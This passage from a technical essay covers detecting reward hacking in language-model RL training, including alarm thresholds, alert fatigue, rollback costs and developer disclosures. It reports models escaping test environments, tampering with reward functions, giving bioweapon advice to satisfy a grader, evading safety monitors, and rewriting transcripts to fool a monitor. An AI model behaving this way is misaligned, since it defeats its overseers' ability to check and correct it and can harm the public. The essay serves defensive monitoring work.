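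RHDA's false-alarm rate is unknown because the researchers report no detector results for the two CHERRL runs without hacking, or for the policies they trained on each dataset without a planted bonus. Even if RHDA raised no alarms in four such runs, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 53% at the 95% confidence level.

The false-alarm rate matters more if the agent works during training, because it would have to search repeatedly. Searching every 20 steps of the running example would mean 20 searches, which would cost about a dollar in total at the published cost per search. If each search had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of healthy runs would have at least one.

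## Setting alarm thresholds when hacking is rare and reviewers are few

If each search of a run has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 searches will produce one false alarm on average. At the same rate, 102,400 rollouts without hacking would produce about 5,120. People have to check the alarms, so the developer's choice of threshold also determines the reviewers' workload.

### Why most early flags are false

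The earlier formula for precision is Bayes' theorem applied to flags. It is easier to use as odds, the ratio of correct flags to false ones. With base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$,

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{r}{f}.$$

A flag multiplies the odds of hacking by $r/f$, the detector's *likelihood ratio*. The detector in the running example has 70% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, so its ratio is 14. If 0.1% of rollouts are hacks, a flag raises the odds from 1 to 999 to 14 to 999, a precision of 1.4%. Over the whole run, the detector flags 72 of 102 hacks and 5,115 honest rollouts. At five minutes per flag, one person would need about eleven working weeks to read them all.

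*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about computer security. Its example is a small network that logs a million records a day and has two break-ins a day, each affecting ten records. A detector with 70% recall and one false alarm per 100,000 normal records has a precision of 58%. At one false alarm per 1,000 normal records, precision is about 2% even if the detector catches everything. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such systems, because recall hardly affects precision. The same holds for the training run. Perfect recall would raise precision from 1.4% to only 2.0%, while a precision of 50% would require a false-positive rate of 0.07%.

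No detector in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* comes close to that rate without missing most hacks. On the `run_tests` environment, the language model Kimi K2.5 caught 87% of hacks at a false-positive rate of 4.7%, and Qwen3 235B caught 67% at 3.5%. Both have a likelihood ratio of about 19, so at a base rate of 0.1%, just under 2% of the cases they flagged would be hacks.

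The researchers' probe did worse, partly because its threshold did not transfer to the coding task. They set it for a 5% false-positive rate on the probe's validation data, but the rate on the coding task was 9.6%, with a recall of 51%. The higher rate would nearly double the false flags in the running example. For their other two environments, the researchers mention the alternative of measuring the rate on the first 15 to 20 training steps. Twenty steps produce 5,120 rollouts, enough to measure a 5% rate to within about 0.6 percentage points if the flags are independent and hacking is still rare.

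Tightening the threshold doesn't solve the problem. At its strictest setting, the probe flagged only 0.8% of honest rollouts but caught just 13% of hacks. If 0.1% of rollouts were hacks, only 1.6% of the rollouts it flagged would be hacks.

### Alerting on environments

The base rate depends on whether the developer counts rollouts or environments. Suppose the run draws on 1,000 environments, of which 100 have a flaw that the policy can exploit. A detector that examines whole environments, with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, flags 80 flawed environments and 45 sound ones, so its precision is 64%. Its likelihood ratio is 16, only slightly higher than the rollout detector's 14, so nearly all the improvement in precision comes from the higher base rate.

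A base rate of 10% is plausible, at least for a large, hastily built collection of environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix when it froze changes to them in spring 2026. Those flags also covered broken tasks and misconfiguration, so the share with an exploitable flaw may have been lower. At a base rate of 3%, precision would fall to 33%.

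Reviewing an environment takes longer than reading a rollout. If each environment takes two hours, reviewing the 125 alerts takes 250 hours, or about 3 hours for each flaw found. Reviewing the rollout flags takes 6 hours for each hack found, and many of those hacks will be the same exploit. Repairing an environment also prevents later hacks that use the same flaw.

In security logs, a single break-in can produce far more alerts than an analyst needs. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed a break-in at a US supercomputing centre in November 2021. The attacker got into one database server and used it to attack other machines, which set off about 1,100 alerts. Of these, 1,069 were for the same kind of login attempt, though an analyst needed only one alert, about the compromised server.

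However, grouping flags by environment does not guarantee the 80% recall. If the run's 102 hacks are spread over 100 flawed environments, each has about one hack among its 102 rollouts. The rollout detector raises about five false flags in each environment, so one more flag would go unnoticed. Finding such flaws requires examining the environment itself, for example by reading the grader's code or having a model try to cheat it.

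Counting flags works much better when hacks are concentrated in a few environments. Suppose all 102 hacks come from five environments, with about 20 in each. If the developer sets the alert threshold at 13 flags per environment, alerts will be raised for nearly all five and for only one or two of the 995 sound environments. Precision is then about 75%, compared with 1.4% when the same flags are treated individually.

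That figure depends on errors being independent. A correlation of only 0.02 between false flags in the same environment would triple the variance of the count, so 13 flags would be only about two standard deviations above the honest average. Comparing each environment with its own flag rate at an early checkpoint would remove much of this problem.

Counting by environment is also slow. With 16 tasks per step and 1,000 environments, each environment comes up about six times in 400 steps. Alerts before a run should still be about environments, but during the run an alarm on the overall flag rate can give the first warning. The counts by environment then help reviewers decide where to look.

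Alerts about single rollouts make sense when hacking is widespread, because the running example's detector has a precision of 61% at a base rate of 10%. They also make sense for behaviour that can do harm the first time it happens, since waiting for 13 cases would be too late. For example, Anthropic built a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

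### What false alarms do to reviewers

*Alert fatigue* is the decline in attention that follows a long series of false alarms. Most of the direct evidence comes from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks.

Such a centre can receive far more alerts than people can read. The supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied had nine security staff and received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day. About 0.01% of the alerts were connected with successful attacks. A router has automatically handled some of the rest since 2020.

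Many of these alarms are technically correct. Yang and colleagues classed 49% as *benign triggers*, in which a rule matched what it was supposed to match but the activity had a legitimate reason. At least another 27% were attacks that failed. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) takes the figure in its title from one analyst's estimate, and it also reports that most such alarms were benign triggers. One company sold a product with a name like "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack.

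Legitimate behavior will also trigger alarms during a training run. If a task asks the policy to write tests, a rule that flags changes to test files will fire on every attempt. Exempting that one task is safer than loosening the rule everywhere, but someone has to check that the exemption doesn't also cover tampering with the grader.

Alahmadi and colleagues also recount the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target. A new detection system spotted the malware, and staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to the security team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Security staff had switched off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. The researchers suggest scepticism about alarms played a part, though one case isn't enough to establish that.

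In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 volunteers recruited through a university judged simulated alarms about logins from two distant cities. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The median participant in the second group took 40% longer. Median precision was 33% in that group, compared with 80% in the first, although both groups caught about the same share of real attacks.

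The base rate again explains most of the difference in precision. In the first group, a recall of 83% and a precision of 80% imply that participants escalated about 21% of the false alarms. Someone who escalated real attacks and false alarms at these rates would have a precision of about 39% in the second group, which had 7 real attacks and 43 false alarms. The average share of correct decisions was also almost identical, at 75% and 76%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that false alarms slow people down, but only weak evidence that they impair judgement. It lasted an hour, which may be too short for fatigue to develop. The paper cites an earlier study of phishing emails in which detection got worse, but only when 99% of cases were harmless. That is close to the running example, where 98.6% of rollout flags are false.

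Experienced analysts also dismiss real alarms. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts six cases from their own security operations centre, with their usual tools and 30 minutes in total. The analysts classified 83% of the cases correctly, but four of the six alarms were false, so an analyst who dismissed every alarm would have scored 67%. Three of the 12 dismissed a real alarm about a computer that was contacting an attacker's server.

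Only 31% of decisions were correct and had a valid explanation. In one case, 11 analysts correctly dismissed the alarm, but only one could explain why it was false. Analysts often complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the database of the centre's machines. Those who did best compared several sources before deciding. These results are a reason for teams that review training environments to require a specific explanation for each dismissal and to put the grader's code, the rollout and the environment's history on one page.

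### The flags that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed

Anthropic has described the same failure in its own training runs. By spring 2026 it had an automated review of all environments before and during training, and a person had to decide what to do about each flag. The company was producing more environments than it could vet, and reward hacks and misconfigurations began to appear faster than it could filter or fix them. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and those flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

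The company gives no numbers for the dismissals and doesn't say why they happened. Reviewers might have been fatigued, the flags might have come with too little evidence, or reviewers might have lacked a clear standard for what counts as a flaw. These causes need different remedies. For example, adding evidence to the flags would not help if reviewers had stopped reading them out of fatigue.

Reviewers who wrongly dismiss flags can leave as many flawed environments in training as the detector misses. In the example with 1,000 environments, the detector flags 80 of the 100 flawed ones and misses 20. A quarter of analysts dismissed the real alarm about the attacker's server. If reviewers dismiss the same share of the 80 correct flags, another 20 flawed environments stay in training, and the combined recall of detector and reviewers is 60%.

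Anthropic also trained a large model on 80 real environments that had been hacked in earlier runs or had turned out to be hackable, to test what such environments can do to a model. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. The experiment concentrated flawed environments in the training, so it doesn't show how much damage a few overlooked ones would do in a normal mix.

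A backlog grows whenever flags arrive faster than the team can resolve them. If 20 flagged environments arrive each week and the team can resolve 15, 60 will be waiting after 12 weeks, and a new flag will wait four weeks for a decision. Raising the detector's threshold shortens the queue only by leaving some flaws undetected, and it does nothing about confirmed flaws that still need repair.

If flagged environments stay in training while they wait for review, the policy learns more hacks each week, whereas the developer loses only some training data by taking them out. In the example, setting aside all 125 flagged environments removes 80% of the flawed ones and 5% of the sound ones. That seems worthwhile unless the 45 sound environments are concentrated in a skill the developer particularly needs to train.

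Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with the environments' owners to improve the detector's precision. Stricter criteria should reduce wrong dismissals but will probably also lengthen each review. In the backlog example, if each review took a third longer, the team's weekly capacity would fall from 15 reviews to about 11, and the queue would grow nearly twice as fast.

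### Spending a fixed number of reviews

A team that can review ten environments a day can pick the ten with the highest scores. Dervovic and colleagues describe a version for payments, in which the bank decides what share $\epsilon$ of transactions it can inspect. The bank sorts $n$ past transactions from highest to lowest score and uses the score of transaction number $\epsilon n$ as the threshold for new ones.

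With a fixed threshold, the number of flags rises during an outbreak. In the running example, it goes from 13 per step to 96 when half the rollouts hack. Reviewing a fixed number of rollouts instead keeps the workload constant, which is sensible because reviewers don't need to read 96 copies of the same exploit. But a constant workload won't show that an outbreak has begun, so the developer still has to plot the total number of flags.

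Ranking can fail if too many cases get the same score. With judges like METR's, which rarely gave intermediate scores, thousands of flags might tie at the top. A reviewer who read 200 of the example's 5,187 flags in random order would find about three hacks. A developer could break the ties by putting lone successes on hard tasks first, since these have the largest effect on the policy, or by selecting only one flag per environment.

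*Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of detection rules at a security operations centre, found that rules made significantly more work for analysts if they lacked a limit on repeated alerts (*throttling*), did not separate successful attacks from failed ones, or relied on an indirect sign of an attack. For training runs, this suggests sending one alert for each exploit in each environment and checking whether the suspicious action changed the score. The study also found that broad rules add work, so a developer who uses them to catch unfamiliar exploits should expect more false alarms.

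Another way to save reviewers' time is to run a detector that needs little compute first, then a more compute-intensive one on whatever it flags. The table combines each of the probe's three measured settings with Kimi K2.5 as the second detector. The calculations assume that 0.1% of 102,400 rollouts involve hacking and that the two detectors' errors are independent.

| First detector | Rollouts the judge reads | Hacks among final alerts, of 102 | False alerts | Precision |
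|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, strict | 832 | 12 | 38 | 23% |
| Probe, middle | 9,873 | 45 | 462 | 9% |
| Probe, loose | 40,702 | 78 | 1,909 | 4% |
| None | 102,400 | 89 | 4,808 | 2% |

Using two stages can reduce both computation and false alerts, but the second stage can't recover hacks that the first misses. The first stage should therefore have a looser threshold than it would if people reviewed its flags directly. The precision figures are also optimistic, because honest rollouts that the probe wrongly flags are probably unusual in some way, and the same feature may cause the judge to flag them too. If the judge wrongly flagged 20% of the honest rollouts it received from the middle setting, there would be nearly 2,000 false alerts, and precision would fall to about 2%.

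A developer could also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies", because acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare, and ignoring the signals makes the detection system useless. In a training run, the developer might hold back an alert until an environment has been flagged on two separate occasions. Each environment comes up so rarely, though, that the second flag could come too late if hacking spreads quickly.

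### Finding out what the detector misses

All of these methods direct reviewers to cases that the detector already rates as suspicious, so they can't show what it misses. Yang and colleagues found that 4 of the 11 successful attacks they investigated were undetectable from the network alerts. They knew about those attacks only because the centre kept separate reports of its investigations.

A random audit of unflagged cases can fill this gap, but auditing individual rollouts is impractical when hacking is rare. In the running example, the 97,213 unflagged rollouts include about 31 hacks, so a reviewer who reads 300 of them has a 91% chance of finding none. Even then, the 95% confidence limit would allow up to 1% of the unflagged rollouts, or about 970, to be hacks. The detector's recall could then be as low as 7%.

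Environments are more practical to audit, again because of the base rate. Of the 875 unflagged environments, 20 are flawed. Auditing 60 at random gives about a 75% chance of finding at least one flawed environment. If the auditors find none, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the detector's recall is at least about 65%. At two hours each, the audit takes 120 hours, roughly half as long as reviewing all the alerts.

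A developer can get more from the same effort by sampling environments with borderline scores more heavily. If the audit covers case $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, an unbiased estimate of the number of missed flaws is

$$\hat N_{\text{missed}}=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{flaws found}}\frac{1}{\pi_i}.$$

For example, the team might audit one in five of the environments that scored just below the threshold and one in fifty of those that scored lower. Each flaw found in the first group then counts as five in the estimate, and each flaw in the second counts as fifty. A single flaw in the second group therefore changes the estimate a great deal, so the team should report a range.

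To measure how often reviewers wrongly dismiss flags, the developer can have a second reviewer recheck a random sample of dismissed flags, or add a few environments with known flaws to the queue and count how many the reviewers dismiss. Adding known flaws would also raise the share of flags in the queue that are real, which might help keep reviewers alert. Nobody appears to have tested this with training environments.

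Audits also supply labels that alerts can't. Suppose half of all hacks use an empty `run_tests` and half weaken individual tests, and the detector catches 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. Reviewers then label nine empty functions for every weakened test. A new detector trained on those labels would have few examples of weakened tests and might become even worse at finding them. Hacks that the detector flagged but reviewers dismissed would be labeled as honest work, so the new detector would learn to repeat the reviewers' mistake.

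Dal Pozzolo and colleagues described this bias in card fraud in 2018. Investigators label the few transactions behind each day's alerts, while labels for the others arrive later, largely through customers' complaints. The researchers trained one model on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed ones, then combined their scores, because alerted transactions are not representative of ordinary ones. A training run has no customers to complain, so a random audit is probably the only source of representative labels.

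### Choosing the threshold from the costs

The trade-off between false alarms and delay, which an AMOC curve plots, also gives a rule for when to stop a run. Let $S$ be the cost of a false stop, $L$ the extra cost of stopping a hacking run only at the next chance to notice, and $p$ the probability of hacking given the alarm. Stopping has the lower expected cost when $pL$ exceeds $(1-p)S$, so the developer should stop if

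$$p>\frac{S}{S+L}.$$

Suppose a false stop wastes the equivalent of 20 training steps and a late stop wastes 60. The developer should then stop if the probability of hacking is above 25%. If a quick look at some transcripts uses the equivalent of one step and could save the same 60, it is worth doing at any probability above 1.6%.

If one run in ten develops hacking, a CUSUM alarm that catches 90% of those runs and sounds in 4% of healthy ones will be correct 71% of the time it sounds, which is enough to justify stopping the run. An alarm that catches 95% of hacking runs but also sounds in half of healthy ones will be correct 17% of the time, which justifies reading some transcripts before anyone stops the run. A single rollout flag has a precision of 1.4%, slightly too low to justify even reading transcripts.

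These costs depend on the size of the run. Wong and colleagues used 8 to 12 GPU-hours for each run like the one in our example, so 60 steps take less than two GPU-hours. A team training a model that small might reasonably let the run finish and inspect it afterwards. For a frontier model, where losing a few days of training is very expensive, paying someone to check doubtful alarms at night makes sense.

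The same comparison can set the threshold of a detector whose flags people read. Each time the developer loosens the threshold, recall rises by $\Delta r$ and the false-positive rate by $\Delta f$. The number of extra false flags for each extra hack is

$$\frac{1-b}{b}\times\frac{\Delta f}{\Delta r}.$$

The developer should keep loosening the threshold until this number exceeds the number of false flags worth reading to catch one more hack. The table applies the rule to the probe's three settings.

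| Change of setting | Extra false flags per extra hack, 0.1% hacking | Extra false flags per extra hack, 10% hacking |
|---|---|---|
| From no flags to strict | 61 | 0.6 |
| From strict to middle | 231 | 2.1 |
| From middle to loose | 813 | 7.3 |

If a developer is willing to read five false flags to find one more hack, the middle setting is best when 10% of rollouts contain hacks. When only 0.1% do, it isn't worth having people read individual flags, even at the strict setting. The threshold should therefore loosen as hacking becomes more common, until reviewers understand the exploit and no longer learn anything from further examples.

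For monitors that penalise or remove flagged rollouts, Wong and colleagues recommend high recall even at a high false-positive rate. The training software acts on these flags without a reviewer, so wrongly removing a rollout with no hacking wastes one of the 256 in that step, a much smaller loss than five minutes of a reviewer's time.

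## What to do when an alarm fires

Training software can drop a flagged rollout automatically, but an alarm about the whole run needs a human decision. Waiting may let the policy learn more of the exploit, while a drastic response to a false alarm wastes days of training. The developer should therefore start with the steps that take the least work, confirming the alarm on a sample, measuring how far the behaviour has spread and finding the earliest affected checkpoint. The developer can then continue the run while monitoring it, remove an environment, repair its grader, roll back to an earlier checkpoint or stop the run.

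### Confirming the alarm

Suppose the alarm in the running example fires at step 227, 20 steps after onset by the gap rule. About 34% of rollouts now hack, up from 1% before the outbreak, and about 88% of the rollouts that the usual detector flags are hacks, up from 12%. A reviewer who reads ten flagged rollouts from different tasks should find about nine hacks if the alarm is right and about one if nothing has changed. A single hack doesn't confirm an outbreak, but without an outbreak, five or more would turn up less than 1% of the time.

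If an alarm fires earlier, reviewers need a larger sample of flags because fewer of them are correct. At step 181, when 5% of rollouts contain hacks, only 42% of flags are correct. If the reviewers read 20 flags and require at least six to be hacks, they will confirm a real outbreak 91% of the time and a false alarm 3% of the time. At five minutes per flag, four people can read all 20 in 25 minutes.

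OpenAI's monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is false. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes the pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI, the teams are responsible for it.

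This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which suits behaviour that could do harm outside the run. But if the problem is an empty `run_tests`, another half-hour of training does little damage, and pausing whenever reviewers are unsure would interrupt many healthy runs.

Reviewers should examine the policy's actions before reading its explanation. In its September assessment of incidents in which Claude models entered real computer systems, Anthropic tested new monitors that read the models' reasoning. The monitors missed the most serious case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each tool output without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise a real system.

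### Measuring the spread

Once reviewers can describe the exploit, the developer can search the whole log for it. At step 227 of the running example, the log contains 58,112 rollouts, which is too many for people to read, but a program can scan them all.

Anthropic learned the value of a complete scan when it looked for other cases of unintended internet access. Its first search, by an AI agent over roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, for signs such as public IP addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this scan flagged and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The scan left only 1.9% of the transcripts to review, which would be about 1,100 rollouts in the running example.

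The developer should count the matches by environment and by step. Counts by environment show whether the behaviour has spread to tasks that don't reward it, in which case removing the original environment may not be enough. Counts by step help show whether training is rewarding the behaviour. Anthropic found instances of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in training transcripts, but the rate did not rise during training. It concluded that its environments probably did not directly reward this reasoning, and it found no single root cause. In a case like that, returning to a checkpoint from a few days earlier would probably not help much.

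The developer can find the earliest affected checkpoint by running saved checkpoints on one fixed set of tasks. Counts from the log are less reliable because the tasks differ from step to step. If the software saves a checkpoint every 20 steps and the hacking rate never falls, the developer can test the middle checkpoint, discard half the range and repeat. Four tests of 300 rollouts each are enough to search the eleven checkpoints before step 227, and together they use about as many rollouts as five training steps. In the running example, the rate starts to rise at step 148, so the last checkpoint before the rise is from step 140.

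### Choosing a response

| Response | When it makes sense | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Continue under watch | The sample is unclear and the behaviour can't do harm outside the run | One more step to repeat for each step of waiting, if the alarm is right |
| Remove the environment | The exploit works in only a few environments | The training those environments would have provided |
| Repair the grader | The tasks are valuable, or many environments share the flaw | Hours or days of engineering, and a check of the new grader |
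| Roll back | The policy has learned a habit that a repair may not remove | All training since the checkpoint |
| Stop | The behaviour could do harm, or flaws are too common to fix one at a time | Idle hardware and a later release |

Developers can combine these responses. Removing an environment takes minutes, so it makes sense to do that first while engineers repair the grader. A rollback requires either removing the environment or repairing the grader, because training will otherwise expose the policy to the same flaw again.

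The hardest choice is often whether to roll back the policy as well as repair the flaw. When Beigi and colleagues switched a policy to correct tests, it almost stopped hacking, but it quickly resumed when the flawed tests returned. A repair can therefore stop the behaviour quickly but leave the policy ready to resume it in any environment with a similar flaw.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a faulty dataset of examples that began with misbehaviour already written in. The examples were meant to teach the model to report the misbehaviour, but a bug also trained the model to imitate it. Afterwards, the model was about twice as likely as Mythos Preview at a comparable point to continue harmful behaviour that someone had started for it. Fixing the bug largely corrected this, but Anthropic still restarted training from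 a point before the dataset was used for the models that became Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company called this "an abundance of caution", while thezvi argues that a developer should always go back, within reason.

When monitoring detects a reward hack, Anthropic thinks the right response is to find and fix the cause, such as a wrong reward signal or a flaw in the environment. It builds a small, fixed test that reproduces the problem and uses it to develop the fix. It does not use the original monitors during this work, so they can still provide independent evidence of whether the fix worked. Penalising or screening the flagged rollouts is a different approach, and its success depends on whether the policy adapts to the detector.

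### Anthropic's rollback, freeze and pause

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview, which it later released to a small group of customers. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer in the prompt, but the model also wrote these notes on tasks that didn't. It was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats.

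Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour appeared and changed the environments so that the model would not learn it again. Removing the environments that had a reviewer would probably not have been enough, because the behaviour had already spread beyond them. Anthropic does not report how many steps or how much compute the three days represented. The rollback didn't end reward hacking in the run. In April, Anthropic wrote that it had "mitigated but not eliminated" the direct effects of reward hacking on Mythos Preview.

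By then Anthropic had a backlog of unvetted environments and had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is doing. It traced the error to several misconfigurations in the software behind its environments and found other faults in the process.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. One group rebuilt the software and the review process while the environments' owners tested and fixed their own work. Rewards and environments now had to follow an agreed specification. The flagged environments, which made up over 10% of the production mix, had to be repaired and pass a new certification before they could enter another training run.

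Such a freeze delays new environments, but training can continue on sound ones. When many flaws have a common cause, a freeze is better than repeated rollbacks. The leak of written reasoning shows how hard such a cause can be to remove. According to Anthropic's August figures, as thezvi quotes them, reasoning leaked in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic admitted that it had believed almost all the sources of the leak were gone and then found more. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after an earlier error of this kind. Certification can't guarantee a sound environment, and Anthropic acknowledges that some flaws still get through and that reviewers have wrongly dismissed some flags.

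The third response followed the security incidents that Anthropic disclosed that summer. The company paused its higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks. During the pause, it built a version of its escape classifier for use in training, designed to avoid rewarding the model for evading it. By the end of August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for manual review and others for a better version of the classifier.

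OpenAI's pause was broader. After its models breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold while the company gathered evidence from smaller ones. Neither company has published what its pause cost. Pausing only the risky environments lets other training continue, but the developer must be able to tell which environments are risky.

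### What late detection can leave behind

A late response wastes compute and, more seriously, lets the policy keep learning from reward hacking. Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack until late in training, when rolling back to an early checkpoint discards the most work.

Anthropic trained a Claude Opus-class model in 80 hackable environments to test the effect of such training. It then placed the model in scenarios based partly on the summer's incidents, and another language model simulated the result of every tool call.

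The trained model was strongly motivated to achieve high scores. It escaped its test environment, tampered with its reward function, and was willing to satisfy a grader by giving advice on building bioweapons. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

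The experiment supports the view that heavy exposure to hackable environments is dangerous. Its strongest evidence is the comparison with the earlier version, which differs only in lacking the extra training. But Anthropic's summary gives no rates for these behaviours, and the experiment doesn't show how they grew from step to step, so we can't tell from it whether an alarm 20 steps earlier would have made a difference. The damage may also be partly reversible, since Anthropic found evidence that environments designed to train good behaviour can substantially reduce reward hacking.

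### What developers disclose about monitoring

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published some details of the monitoring systems that raise these alarms. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, describes an automated check of environments before training. The check found numerous flaws, which were then repaired, but Anthropic has not measured its effectiveness and knows that it missed some environments. During the run, Anthropic used tools that summarise transcripts in stages to review several hundred thousand of them, according to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the model's system card.

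Anthropic also tested a key part of its training monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks. The monitor detected about 90% of the hacks often enough that they would have been rated a severe issue had they emerged during training. This figure is a share of the hacks in the test set, so it doesn't measure recall on individual rollouts. The monitor did not reliably detect a confident wrong answer that a grader accepted, or some hacks in which the model did only the part of the task that was scored.

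Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of detected hacks to make them less noticeable. A single rewrite lowered detection rates by 1 to 60%, but every hack would still have counted as severe. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks would no longer have counted as severe. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor.

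OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system that monitors all internal use of Astra that involves tools. The system pages people who can stop the work, and OpenAI paused any work that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In future runs, an alarm that relies on written reasoning may therefore fire later or not at all.

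### A rollback decision in numbers

Return to the alarm at step 227, and suppose that each step of a large run costs \$10,000 and takes half an hour. If the alarm is right, going back to step 140 means repeating 87 steps:

$$\underbrace{20}_{\text{detection delay}}+\underbrace{59}_{\text{rise before onset}}+\underbrace{8}_{\text{distance to checkpoint}}=87.$$

The detection delay accounts for less than a quarter of the total. Most of the loss comes from the 59 steps in which hacking was spreading but had not yet reached the gap rule's threshold.

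If one run in ten develops hacking, the CUSUM alarm from the previous section is false 29% of the time. Suppose also that a developer who ignores a correct alarm discovers the hacking only at the end of the run and has to repeat the 260 steps since step 140.

| Response | Expected steps lost | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alarm | 0.71 × 260 = 185 | \$1.85 million |
| Roll back immediately | 87 | \$870,000 |
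| Check for one step, then roll back if confirmed | 1 + 0.71 × 87 = 63 | \$630,000 |

Two people can read ten flagged rollouts within one step, and at this stage of the hacking a sample of that size almost never misleads. The check therefore saves \$240,000 on average. An alarm at step 190 would shorten the rollback to 50 steps and save another \$370,000 whenever the hacking was real.

The table excludes repair time. A day of idle hardware would cost \$480,000, so if only a few environments have the flaw, the developer should restart without them and add them back later. If an exploit works in every environment, such as an empty `run_tests`, the developer needs to fix the flaw before restarting.

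The developer could also repair the grader and continue from step 227. If hacking fades as quickly as it did for Beigi and colleagues, this wastes perhaps 20 steps. But if the remaining habit later ruins the model, the developer has to repeat the 260 steps after all. With $q$ as the chance of that, rolling back now is cheaper when

$$20+260q>87,$$

or when $q$ is above about 26%. Nobody has published an estimate of $q$. A developer with many unchecked environments should probably assume a high value, because each one might revive the habit.

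OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. Over 400 steps, that equals the inference for 80 steps. If one run in ten develops hacking, reducing the number of steps lost to a rollback from 260 to 87 saves at most 17 steps per run on average. Monitoring this intensive would therefore use more compute than shorter rollbacks save, and the main reason for it is to prevent harm.

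### Returning to a checkpoint that only looks clean

The policy at step 140 still hacks in 1% of rollouts. A developer who tests that checkpoint with 50 rollouts has a 61% chance of seeing no hacks and may wrongly conclude that it is clean. With 300 rollouts, the chance of seeing at least one hack rises to 95%. The same problem would arise with every checkpoint in the running example, because the policy hacked at that rate from the start.

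If the grader still has its flaw after the rollback, the policy will learn to exploit it again. On average, the policy will be back at 34% hacking after 87 steps, which will have cost the developer \$870,000.

Restarting from a checkpoint with much less hacking delays its return by a much smaller factor than it reduces the hacking rate. If the odds of hacking grow by 5% per step, a policy that starts at a 1% hacking rate reaches 50% in 92 steps, while one that starts at 0.01% takes 184, so a hundredfold lower starting rate only doubles the time. Establishing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01% would also take about 30,000 rollouts without a single hack, which is as many as 117 steps of training produce.

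The repair therefore matters more than the choice of checkpoint. Before restarting, the developer can use the repaired grader to rescore the hacks already in the log, of which there are about 2,500 by step 227. If any still pass, the repair is incomplete. This check is especially useful for the `run_tests` loophole, because policies exploited it in several ways and a patch might block only some of them.

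Even after the flaw is completely fixed, the policy may be slow to stop trying the exploit. On a task that the policy can't solve, a failed hack now scores the same as every other attempt, so the update doesn't discourage it. Only easier tasks, where some honest attempts pass, can train the policy out of using the exploit.

A healthy curve at step 240 after the restart is only weak evidence of success, because reward hacking can start dozens of steps earlier or later in another run of the same recipe. The developer should keep testing checkpoints on the fixed set of tasks until well past step 300.

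## Whether the model adapts to the detector

Testing checkpoints after a restart is useful only while the detector remains accurate. If a policy's training depends on the detector's flags, the policy can change to avoid detection, as fraudsters do.

### A game between a filter and a spammer

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treat detection as a game between a classifier and an adversary. They argue that methods that only track gradual changes in the data are not enough here, because the data change in response to the classifier.

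In their main example, the classifier is a spam filter. It gains a little from each correct decision, loses a little when spam gets through and loses much more when it blocks an honest message. The spammer gains $\Delta U$ for each spam message that gets through and pays a cost $W(x,x')$ to change message $x$ into $x'$. The spammer's best reply is to find the cheapest change that gets the message past the filter, and to make it only if

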